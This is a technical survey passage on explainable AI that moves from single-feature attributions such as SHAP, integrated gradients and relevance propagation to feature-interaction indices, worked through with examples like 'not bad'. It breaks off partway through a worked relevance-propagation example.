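# From feature importance to feature interactions and concepts in explainable AI

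## What scores for single features leave out

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that studies why a model produced a particular output. It mostly deals with models such as deep neural networks, which compute an answer through many layers of arithmetic that nobody can follow by reading the numbers inside. The most common kind of explanation scores each part of the input, such as a pixel of an image, a word of a review, or a column of a patient's record, by how much it contributed to the result. Two other kinds developed alongside it from the late 2010s. One scores combinations of inputs, such as two words that mean something different together than apart. The other explains outputs through concepts, which are properties people can recognise and name, such as stripes or negation.

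Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that researchers compute them for an already trained model that was not designed to be explainable. For example, the scoping review *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* found post hoc methods in 305 of 371 studies from 2017 to 2024. Only 21 used models that are transparent by construction, such as small decision trees.

### Attribution, masking and the baseline

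A feature is one unit of the input that a method can score or remove. An attribution is a number that represents how much a feature contributed to one prediction. In the formal definition from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a model *f* turns an input *x* with *d* features into a single number, such as its score for the class "cat". An attribution method then returns *d* numbers that divide this prediction among the features. For images, people usually draw these numbers as colours over the pixels and call the picture a heatmap.

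A natural way to find out what a feature contributed is to remove it. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the researcher masks the feature by replacing its value with a stand-in, called the baseline, such as a grey patch, a mask token in place of a word, or the average of a column. The masked score *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in the set *S* keep their real values. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods, many of which look unrelated, all simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the measurements as a score.

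Feature scores depend on the choice of baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) asked for a baseline that carries no signal and gets a score near zero from the model. They used a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text, though the zero vector corresponds to no actual text. Another option is to average the model's output over many replacement values drawn from data, but these values may not fit the other features. If age is masked in a medical record that also contains the entry "pregnant", drawing ages at random produces pregnant patients of eighty, and the model's output for them may mean little. Drawing only ages that fit the rest of the record avoids this, and Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. However, it requires an estimate of how all the features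 depend on one another, which is hard to get. The two ways of drawing values give the same masked scores only if the features are independent.

### Three ways to divide a prediction

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Start with everything masked, add the features one at a time in some order, and note how far the masked score moves when feature *i* arrives. Do this for every possible order and take the average. For a set *N* of *d* features, the formula is

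$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output that feature *i* causes when the features in *S* are already present. The fraction is the share of all *d*! orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named these scores SHAP and proved that they are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores and the baseline output add up to the model's output. Second, a feature that is already missing from the input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall. Exact scores take a lot of computation because a sentence of twenty words has more than a million subsets, so in practice programs estimate them from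 a sample.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, do without subsets. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Taken at the input alone it can miss a feature entirely. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards: at *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* produced the whole output. The remedy is to collect gradients along the straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

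$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, and 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximate them well enough. They can differ from Shapley values. If the model computes the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the first number, while the Shapley value assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that their method is unique, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers had found counterexamples, and give corrected sets of axioms that only integrated gradients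 satisfy.

Relevance propagation explains a prediction using the network's own connections. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) pass the output score backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In the simplest version, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each sent during the prediction. If two neurons sent +3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 2 (invented numbers), they get +3 and −1 back. The total relevance stays the same in every layer. Different ways of dividing relevance can preserve this total, and Bach and colleagues give one that assigns all pixels the same sign, so no pixel could count against the prediction. They therefore define the method by constraints, which several propagation rules satisfy. The method masks nothing,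 although Lundberg and Lee treat it as having an implicit baseline in which every neuron's activation is zero.

Because attribution involves so many choices, different methods give different results. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report theirs.

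### "Not bad"

Suppose a sentiment model gives positive numbers to favourable phrases and negative numbers to unfavourable ones, and its input is "not bad". The masked scores below are invented.

| Words kept | Masked score *v* |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −3 |
| "not bad" | +2 |

Two words can be added in two orders. If "not" comes first, it moves the score from 0 to −1, and "bad" then moves it from −1 to +2, a change of +3. If "bad" comes first, it moves the score from 0 to −3, and "not" then moves it to +2, a change of +5. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of −1 and +5, which is +2. The value of "bad" is the average of +3 and −3, which is 0. The two values sum to the output, +2.

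On its own, "not" lowers the model's score, and "bad" lowers it three times as much. The Shapley value of "bad" is zero only because two large effects cancel. Someone who sees only the list "+2, 0" will think that the model treats "not" as positive and ignores "bad". That would be true of a second model with masked scores of +2 for "not", 0 for "bad" and +2 for the pair, and its Shapley values are also +2 and 0. The list is therefore the same for a model that handles negation and one that simply raises the score whenever "not" appears.

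Integrated gradients have the same problem. Let *a* and *b* go from 0 to 1 as "not" and "bad" replace their baselines, and let the model's output be −*a* − 3*b* + 6*ab*, which fits all four rows of the table. Integrated gradients again give scores of +2 and 0. The term 6*ab* represents the reversal, and its coefficient is the pair's Harsanyi dividend, the effect that belongs to the two words jointly. Both methods split this effect equally, adding 3 to each word's own score.

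### Which features worked together, and what was there

First, lists of single scores do not show which features worked together. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021) illustrate this with the phrase "not good" and with the image patches that contain a dog's ears, nose and eyes. They criticize the popular methods for considering only the effects of individual features. This is a little too strong for Shapley values, since the calculation for "not bad" used the score of the pair. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) describes the problem more exactly, saying that additive explanations absorb the interaction into the scores of the single features.

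How much of an interaction each feature is credited with depends on the method. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) work through the function *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂² in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. Shapley values divide the second term equally between the two features, while integrated gradients give a third of it to *x*₁ and two thirds to *x*₂. In both cases, the reader sees only each feature's total score and cannot tell how much of it came from the interaction.

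The second gap concerns meaning and is clearest with images. A heatmap marks the region that mattered for the prediction but doesn't show what the model recognised there. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recount how a winning entry in an image recognition competition identified horses partly by a copyright watermark, because many of the horse photographs carried one. Heatmaps revealed this only after a person looked at the bright area and saw that it was a watermark. The watermark was easy to recognise, but other cases are harder. Other networks told wolves from huskies mainly by the snow in the picture, and a bright patch of background could equally mean snow, whiteness or the absence of grass. Samek (2024), in the lecture *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, calls this the interpretation gap: the explanation locates the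 important features without identifying them or showing how the model uses them. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, he wants an explanation closer to "dotted plumage, red stripe on the neck or head, small black eye".

Missing interactions and missing concepts are separate problems. The features in "not bad" are already words people understand, but a separate score for each word still leaves out how "not" changes the meaning of "bad". In an image, a complete description of how ten thousand pixels interact would still not include the concept of a watermark.

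The 2017 paper on integrated gradients states at the end that it does not address the interactions between features or the logic of the network. In 2019 Samek and Müller listed both gaps among the field's open problems. They wrote that heatmaps contain "first-order" information, so it remains unclear whether a feature is important by itself or only together with others. A neuroscientist, for example, might want to find groups of brain regions that act together, which a map of important single points does not show. They also named the low level of abstraction as a limitation. Heatmaps do not connect pixels to objects or scenes, so a person has to make that connection and can get it wrong.

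### Two responses beside the old scores

Work on both problems had begun by then. Tsang and colleagues trace the statistical study of interactions to 1843 and the agricultural trials of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted in England, which combined treatments instead of testing each alone. From 2018 to 2021, researchers learned to detect interactions from a neural network's weights and extended both Shapley values and integrated gradients to pairs of features. The first methods for matching a network's internal units with nameable concepts, and for testing whether a user-defined concept matters to a prediction, date from 2017 and 2018. Samek and Müller already cite them.

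Both lines of research are now large. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) lists uses of interaction scores in language models, in models that match images with text, and in valuing training data. *Position* (2026), a survey of explainability papers conducted with help from a language model, classifies 31% of them as concept-based explanation. That share includes work on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few learned directions. It also overlaps with other categories, so the figure is rough.

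Neither line of research has replaced feature scores, least of all among people who apply explanations to their own problems. In *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, a scoping review from September 2026, 27 of the 47 black-box models with a stated explanation method used SHAP. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, from October 2026, found that 21 of 32 studies used Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for image networks, or one of its variants, and five used relevance propagation. Both reviews cover medicine, and other fields may differ. Some newer methods also build on the old scores. Baniecki and colleagues divide a feature's existing attribution into a part due to that feature alone and a part due to each of the other features, and these parts add up to the original score.

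Anyone who explains a prediction through combinations or concepts has to settle four questions. The first is which units to use, such as pairs of words, larger sets, directions inside the network, or properties from a list that a doctor wrote. The second is how to find them. The input already lists the single features, but a sentence of twenty words has over a million possible combinations, and a trained network comes with no list of its concepts. The third is how to score the units, since reasonable rules already give different results for two numbers. The fourth is how to test the resulting explanation. Researchers can ask people whether it helps them, or alter the parts that it ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. Samek and Müller pointed out that the second test is weak because one could easily design an explanation method that optimises for it directly.

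## How to score a combination of features

The joint effect of +6 in "not bad" is a Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi. It is the part of a set's masked score that remains after subtracting the effects of all its smaller subsets. For a set *S* the formula is

$$m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The sign of each term alternates with the number of features left out. For a single feature, the dividend is its masked score minus the score with everything masked. For a pair, it is *v*(both) − *v*(first) − *v*(second) + *v*(none). The masked scores of "not", "bad" and "not bad" were −1, −3 and +2, so the dividends are −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 2 + 1 + 3 = +6 for the pair. They sum to the prediction, +2. The model that raised its score whenever "not" appeared has dividends of +2 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0 for the pair, so dividends distinguish the two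 models even though their Shapley values are the same.

In general, the dividends of all the subsets of *S* add up to *v*(*S*), so no information about the masked scores is lost. Shapley values split each dividend equally among the features in its set, as with the 6 for "not bad".

A set of *n* features has 2ⁿ subsets, each with its own dividend, so a complete list would be unreadable even if it were easy to compute. Methods such as SPEX search for the few large dividends. An interaction index summarises the list by scoring only sets up to a chosen size, usually pairs, and distributing the dividends of larger sets among them.

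### Five ways to pass the larger dividends down

Most of the indices start from the extra effect of two features, *i* and *j*, when the features in some other set *T* are already present:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

If *T* is empty, this is the pair's dividend. An index averages it over many sets *T*, and the choice of weights makes the difference. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index in 1999, extending earlier work by Guillermo Owen on pairs:

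$$I_{\text{Shapley}}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

These weights come from a queue. Tie *i* and *j* together as one block, let the block and the other features arrive in random order, and let *T* be whatever arrived before the block. The Shapley-Taylor index, by Kedar Dhamdhere, Ashish Agarwal and Mukund Sundararajan, leaves the two features separate in the queue and lets *T* be whatever arrived before the first of them:

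$$I_{\text{Taylor}}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

The Banzhaf index has no queue. Each of the other features is present or absent with equal probability:

$$I_{\text{Banzhaf}}=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

Suppose a model has three features and outputs 12 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero dividend is the triple's, which is 12. A pair has an extra effect of 12 when the third feature is present and none when it is absent, so the pair's score is 12 times the probability that the third feature is already present. The Shapley interaction index adds features in random order and treats the pair as one unit, so this probability is one half and the score is 6. Shapley-Taylor orders the pair's members separately, and the third feature comes before both with probability one third,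 so the score is 4. The Banzhaf index includes the third feature with probability one half, which also gives a score of 6.

The single features also need scores. If each gets its Shapley value of 4, the three single scores and the three pair scores of 6 add up to 30, but the output is only 12. The *n*-Shapley values of Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg, which build on earlier work by Lundberg, correct this double counting. At order 2, they keep the pair scores of the Shapley interaction index and subtract half of each pair's score from both of its features, which leaves each feature with 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. Shapley-Taylor avoids the problem by giving each single feature only its own dividend, here 0.

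Faith-Shap, by Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar, reaches its scores by fitting a curve. It looks for the polynomial with only single and pair terms that comes closest to all the masked scores, under the weights that also produce Shapley values, and it requires an exact match for the complete input and the fully masked one. Baniecki and colleagues write the resulting pair score in terms of dividends:

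$$I_{\text{Faith}}=m(\{i,j\})+\sum_{R\supset\{i,j\}}\frac{6}{|R|(|R|+1)}\,m(R)$$

For the triple worth 12, this gives each pair 6 and each single feature −2. No polynomial of this kind can stay at 0 until all three features are present. The closest one predicts −2 with one feature present, 2 with two and 12 with three. The −2 offsets pair terms that would otherwise make the predictions too high, so it doesn't mean that a feature lowers the model's output.

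| Index, up to pairs | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of scores | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 4 | 6 | 30 | How much does one feature's Shapley value depend on the other being present? |
| *n*-Shapley values | −2 | 6 | 12 | The same, corrected so that the scores add up to the prediction |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 4 | 12 | What does each feature do alone, and how can pairs share the rest? |
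| Faith-Shap | −2 | 6 | 12 | Which single and pair terms best reproduce the masked scores? |
| Banzhaf index | 3 | 6 | 27 | How large is the extra effect in a typical random context? |

*n*-Shapley values and Faith-Shap agree here only because the game is so small. If the model instead outputs 12 only when four features are all present, *n*-Shapley values give each pair 4 and each feature −3, Faith-Shap gives 3.6 and −2.4, and Shapley-Taylor gives 2 and 0. The scores add up to 12 under all three methods. Adding a feature's own score to half of each of its pair scores also gives its ordinary Shapley value under all three, which Baniecki and colleagues prove for these indices at order 2.

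### The axioms that separate them

All five rules are linear, so the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each model. They all treat interchangeable features alike and give a score of zero to a feature that never affects the output. *n*-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also satisfy efficiency, which means their scores add up to the change in the prediction, but the Shapley interaction index and the Banzhaf index do not.

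Grabisch and Roubens prioritized a recursive property, which requires the interaction of two features to equal the value of one when the other is present minus its value when the other is absent. In the three-feature game, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 6 if feature 2 is always present and 0 if it is always absent, so their interaction is 6. Shapley-Taylor instead requires that the dividend of any set larger than the chosen order go only to sets of the highest order, so single features keep their pure effects.

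Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) argue for the Banzhaf index on different grounds in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*. They prove that it is the only index with a particular set of four properties. The most practical of these concerns merging features. One program that prepares text for a model may treat "isn't" as a single unit, while another may split it into "is" and "n't". The interaction of "isn't" with a third word should then equal the sum of the interactions of "is" and "n't" with that word. In the game that needs four features, each pair has a Banzhaf score of 3, and after features 1 and 2 merge, the merged feature scores 6 with feature 3. The Shapley interaction index lacks this property, since it gives each original pair 4 but gives the merged feature 6 with feature 3 instead of 8.

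Patel and colleagues also argue from monotonicity, which requires a pair's score to rise if its extra effect grows in some context and shrinks in none. The Shapley-Taylor index can violate this below its highest order. In the three-feature game, each pair gets 4 when the index stops at pairs. When it goes up to triples, each pair gets 0, and would still get 0 if the output were 1,200. Whether this is a defect depends on what the reader wants from a pair score. At order 3, the triple has its own entry of 12 and no pair does anything by itself, so 0 is a fair description. However, someone who looks only at the pairs will conclude that the features do not interact.

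The indices can even differ on whether two features interact at all. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of five features are present. Any two features are enough, so in most contexts the features in a pair are substitutes and the second adds little. The Banzhaf index gives each pair −0.25. The Shapley interaction index gives 0 because, under its weights, the contexts where the features help each other cancel those where they replace each other. Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1 because it divides the output of 1 among ten pairs and assigns 0 to each single feature. If the model instead requires at least four of the five features, the Banzhaf score changes to +0.25 and the other two stay the same.

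A drawback of the Banzhaf index is that its scores do not sum to a quantity a user would recognise. Patel and colleagues show that its pair scores are also the pair coefficients of a best-fitting polynomial. The fit counts all masked inputs equally, and the polynomial need not match the model's prediction. In the three-feature game, the polynomial gives 10.5 for the complete input, while the model gives 12.

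### Applying an attribution method to its own output

Gradients lead to pair scores by another route. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, describe integrated gradients as an operation that takes a function, the model, and returns another function, the attribution of feature *i* at any input. Since the result is again a function of the input, one can apply the operation to it a second time, now for feature *j*. For two different features this gives

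$$a_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+st(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,ds\,dt$$

The second derivative with respect to two features measures how the model's sensitivity to one changes as the other changes. In 2020, Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee introduced integrated Hessians, which use these derivatives to score pairs of features and are named after the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. The scores for feature *i* paired with every feature, including itself, add up to the integrated gradient of *i*. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, the score for any two different features is zero.

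Butler and colleagues extended the idea to triples by applying the operation three times. They drew 500 samples from a known eight-variable formula that included the terms 3*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and *x*₅*x*₆, then fitted a model to them. The second-order and third-order scores matched the interactions in the formula.

The scores that pair a feature with itself are less trustworthy. Take *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂² at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. The output is 10. Changing *x*₁ alone from the baseline adds 1, changing *x*₂ alone adds nothing, and the remaining 9 comes from changing both. Integrated gradients give 4 to *x*₁ and 6 to *x*₂. Integrated Hessians then give 2 for *x*₁ with itself, 4 for *x*₂ with itself, and 2 for each of the two cross-terms. The largest score, 4, is for the effect of *x*₂ alone, which is 0.

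The attribution of *x*₁ is *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂²/3. The second round of integrated gradients is applied to this function and moves both features from the baseline to the input at the same time. As *x*₁ rises, *x*₂ has already moved partway from its baseline, so part of the product term counts as *x*₁'s own effect. That part equals 1, which makes the self-term 2 instead of 1. The total is still right because the second round only divides the attribution from the first.

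Integrated Hessians also moves part of the joint effect into the self-terms in "not bad", and here this changes a sign. If the model computes −*a* − 3*b* + 6*ab*, where *a* and *b* mark the presence of "not" and "bad", "not" gets a self-term of +0.5, although the word alone moves the score by −1. Half of the joint effect of 6 ends up in the self-terms. Applying Shapley values twice has the same flaw. Baniecki and colleagues note a practical problem with integrated Hessians, which is that second derivatives vanish in standard ReLU networks because their output consists of straight pieces with sharp bends between them.

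### The metagame

Baniecki and colleagues fix the leak by keeping feature *i* present throughout and asking how the other features change its attribution. Let φ*ᵢ*(*S*) be the attribution that some method gives feature *i* when only the features in *S* keep their real values. The metagame for *i* is a game among the other features, and the value of a set *S* of them is

$$\nu_i(S)=\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})$$

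The influence of *j* on *i*, which they call a meta-attribution and write φ*ⱼ*→*ᵢ*, is the Shapley value of *j* in this game:

$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]$$

Feature *i*'s own effect is its attribution when everything else is masked. In "not bad", the own effect of "not" is −1, and the presence of "bad" raises its Shapley value by 3, to +2. The own effect of "bad" is −3, and the presence of "not" raises its Shapley value by 3, to 0. Separating each word's own effect from the other word's influence explains the misleading list "+2, 0".

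The underlying method can be any attribution method that still works on masked inputs. The results for *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂² at the same point are as follows.

| Method | *x*₁ alone | *x*₂ alone | Influence of *x*₂ on *x*₁ | Influence of *x*₁ on *x*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Shapley values applied twice | 3.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 10 |
| Metagame with Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
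| Metagame with integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Metagame with gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 28 |

All three metagame versions give the correct pure effects, 1 and 0. The last version's values add up to 28 because multiplying the gradient by the input already overshoots before the metagame decomposes the result. The metagame explains an attribution, so any error in that attribution carries over to the explanation.

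Its scores have a direction, which the older indices lack, but any asymmetry reflects the attribution method as well as the model. Baniecki and colleagues prove that when the scores are based on Shapley values, the influence of *j* on *i* always equals that of *i* on *j*, and each is half the pair's Shapley-Taylor score. With integrated gradients the two influences can differ, and they add up to the Sum of Powers index, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proposed in 2023 to fix the same leak. In the example, *x*₁ influences *x*₂ twice as much as *x*₂ influences *x*₁ because integrated gradients divide a product according to its exponents, and *x*₂ is squared.

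Directional scores can separate two influences that a single score for a pair of features would merge. Baniecki and colleagues trained a tiny 760-parameter network to add and subtract whole numbers, and applied AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In one problem that subtracted −5, AttnLRP gave the minus sign and the −5 attributions of opposite sign. They used the metagame to trace this to two influences. The minus sign moved the attribution of −5 by +5.38, while −5 moved the attribution of the minus sign by −1.95.

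### Do pair scores carry information that single scores miss?

Early evidence came from worked examples. In one, Patel and colleagues applied a language model trained on film reviews to a review that ends by calling the film "not a bad movie". The Banzhaf index gave "not" and "bad" weak scores individually and a strong positive score as a pair. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum around the input and so scores only single words, gave "not" a large weight and "bad" a small one.

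Their second case is easier to check because the model is a small decision tree that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Given a person's age and education, the tree predicts a probability of 0.15. Adding that the person is married raises it to 0.67. Adding a capital gain of $6,021 instead leaves it at 0.15, and adding both raises it to 1.00. The extra effect of the pair is 1.00 − 0.67 − 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.33. Patel and colleagues then changed one leaf of the tree from 0.67 to 0.01. The prediction with both features stayed at 1.00, but the extra effect rose to 0.99 because marriage alone now lowered the probability. The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction scores also rose. Set-QII, an older measure that resets a group of features and records how far the prediction moves, did not change.

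These cases show that pair scores can reveal something that matters, but not how often they do, because the paper picks a few inputs instead of counting such cases across a whole dataset.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, ran larger tests and objected to most of the indices above. In their view, a departure from simple addition is a good way to detect an interaction but a poor way to describe its effect. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 3 and together lower it by 4 (invented numbers). The pair's dividend is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2, because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone. A reader who sees a positive score next to "bad, awful" will probably think the model treats the pair as praise.

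Archipelago detects interactions and scores them in separate steps. To detect an interaction, it squares the extra effect Δ*ᵢⱼ* in two contexts, one with all other features present and one with all of them masked, and averages the results. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features, so detection stays practical. Pairs that share a feature are merged into larger groups until no two groups overlap. Each group's score is *v*(group) − *v*(none), the whole effect of showing only that group. "Bad, awful" scores −4, and "not bad" scores +2, whereas its dividend is +6.

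Tsang and colleagues compared each method's scores for phrases from film reviews with people's sentiment ratings. They used the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores and report similar results for other cut-offs. Archipelago's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.836, and integrated gradients, summed over the words of a phrase, at 0.737. The correlations were much lower for the pair indices, at 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.128 for integrated Hessians and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index. For images, the researchers tested whether each method gave high scores to the regions that contain the predicted object. Archipelago scored 0.919, integrated gradients 0.786 and Shapley-Taylor 0.626, where 0.5 is chance.

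Even a perfect interaction index would be expected to correlate poorly with these ratings, because people rated how positive a phrase is as a whole, while the indices measure only how far a pair departs from the sum of its parts. The better performance of single scores is therefore not good evidence against interaction indices. The test does support the narrower point that interaction scores describe phrases poorly when nobody explains what they measure. It also compares scores with human judgement, and if a model misinterprets a phrase, accurate scores for that model should differ from people's ratings.

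In a separate test with artificial functions, Archipelago's detector found all the interactions, while the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices performed at about chance on three of the four functions. Tsang and colleagues built those three functions around the contexts that their detector examines, so the result mainly confirms that the detector works as intended.

The 2026 metagame experiments cover newer models. In the clearest one, Baniecki and colleagues arranged four photographs, for example of a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, in a grid and gave it to models such as CLIP, which score how well a text matches an image. They measured the share of the interaction between each word and the image that fell on the matching photograph, which would be 0.25 by chance.

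| Method, on CLIP | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heatmap | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Metagame on the attention heatmap | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| FIxLIP (Shapley-style interactions) | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| exCLIP (gradient interactions) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The drop to 0.25 is expected because a single heatmap for the whole text cannot match four words to four photographs. The comparison with the two other interaction methods is more informative. The metagame scores modestly higher than both on CLIP, but on the larger MetaCLIP-2, exCLIP and the best metagame version tie at 0.86 with four objects. Baniecki and colleagues add that the older interaction methods take much longer to compute.

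Their language test is weaker. They wrote 21 prompts and marked two to four interacting pairs of tokens in each (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads). They then checked how highly AttnLRP and its metagame version ranked the marked pairs in Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The metagame picked out "honey" and "butter" in a question about a vegan guest, and "not" and "bad" in a travel review. It recovered more of the marked pairs than AttnLRP did, but the comparison favours it. To rank a pair with AttnLRP, they added the two tokens' scores, which lowers the rank of pairs whose scores cancel. They acknowledge this and call the analysis a qualitative showcase.

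The third experiment concerns the image generator FLUX.1. The ConceptAttention method colours the part of a generated image that belongs to a word such as "cat", but its maps get worse as more words compete. Averaging each word's map over all subsets of the other words, using the Shapley formula, raised the share of correctly labelled pixels from 0.612 to 0.803 on images with several objects from the Pascal VOC collection, and from 0.572 to 0.706 on MS COCO. This improvement is useful, but it comes from averaging over contexts and doesn't use the directional scores between pairs of words.

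### Compared with what?

All these scores are computed from masked inputs, so the choice of baseline can greatly change which interactions they find. Suppose a model multiplies three features and then multiplies the result by 12, and all three features are 1. With a baseline of 0, the only nonzero dividend is the triple's, which is 12. Now suppose each feature is 1 for half of the people in the data and 0 for the rest, and the researcher uses the average, 0.5, as the baseline. The masked score is 1.5 with no features kept at their real values, 3 with one, 6 with two and 12 with all three. All seven dividends are then 1.5, so the pure three-way interaction has become an even mixture of single, pair and triple effects. If one feature's baseline equals its real value and the other two baselines are 0, that feature disappears from the explanation and the other two form a pair worth 12.

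One reply is that the baseline is part of the question. Patel and colleagues give the example of comparing a loan applicant with somebody who has no money in the bank or with somebody who has an average amount. These are different questions and may well have different answers. The reply is reasonable as long as the explanation specifies its baseline and the reader cares about that comparison.

Another reply is to choose a baseline that carries no meaning. Tsang and colleagues replace words with an underscore and argue that real words do not interact with it. In "not very bad", small changes to "not" strongly alter how "very bad" affects the model's output, while small changes to an underscore in its place do not. Their detector relies on this assumption when it skips contexts that mix real and masked features. The assumption is plausible for words but harder to apply to a column such as age,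 where every possible value is someone's age and so carries meaning.

A researcher can also vary the masking and see what changes. In the grid test, Baniecki and colleagues removed words, hid them from the model's attention, or replaced them with a filler, and the results changed by at most 0.05. This is reassuring about the average over many images, but it doesn't show how much the scores for any one image changed. Baniecki and colleagues also say that each way of masking defines a different game.

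Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, replace the artificial stand-in with a real applicant who was refused a loan. They compare this applicant with a changed version who would get the loan, for example one with a checking account and a clean credit history. Masking a feature then means leaving it at the applicant's original value, and the dividends add up to the improvement in the score. They also object to splitting a joint effect equally. Their method divides each feature's change into small steps, treats every step as a player, and adds up the Shapley values of a feature's steps. With one step per feature, this gives the equal split, and as the steps get finer, it approaches the split given by integrated gradients. On a dataset of German credit applicants, the method changed the ranking of the features in 12.3% of cases.

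This suits an applicant who wants to know what to change. It still leaves a choice, because many different changes would turn a refusal into an approval, and each produces its own set of dividends.

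## Tracing pairs, paths and logical formulas through a network

Most of the interaction scores described so far require running the model many times on masked inputs. Relevance propagation runs the model once, then passes the output score backwards through the layers. In its original form it gives one number per feature, so, like Shapley values, it doesn't show the joint effect of the words in "not bad". From 2020 onwards, researchers mainly at the Technical University of Berlin extended it to pairs of features, to paths through a network, and then to logical formulas such as "bad AND NOT not".

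### One layer, worked through

All of these extensions repeat the same step between two layers. One common version of the step is

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}\,\hat w_{j'k}}\,R_k,\qquad \hat w_{jk}=w_{jk}+\gamma\max(0,w_{jk})$$

Here *a*ⱼ is the activation of neuron *j* in the lower layer, *w*ⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron *k* in the layer above, and *R*ₖ is the relevance already assigned to *k*. The researcher chooses γ ≥ 0, and a larger γ gives positive weights more influence.

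Suppose two lower neurons have activations 1 and 2. They feed neuron A with weights 3 and −1 and neuron B with weights 1 and 1. A receives 3 − 2 = 1, B receives 1 + 2 = 3, and the model's output is their sum, 4. A therefore starts with a relevance of 1 and B with a relevance of 3.

| | Share from A | Share from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, γ = 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second neuron, γ = 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
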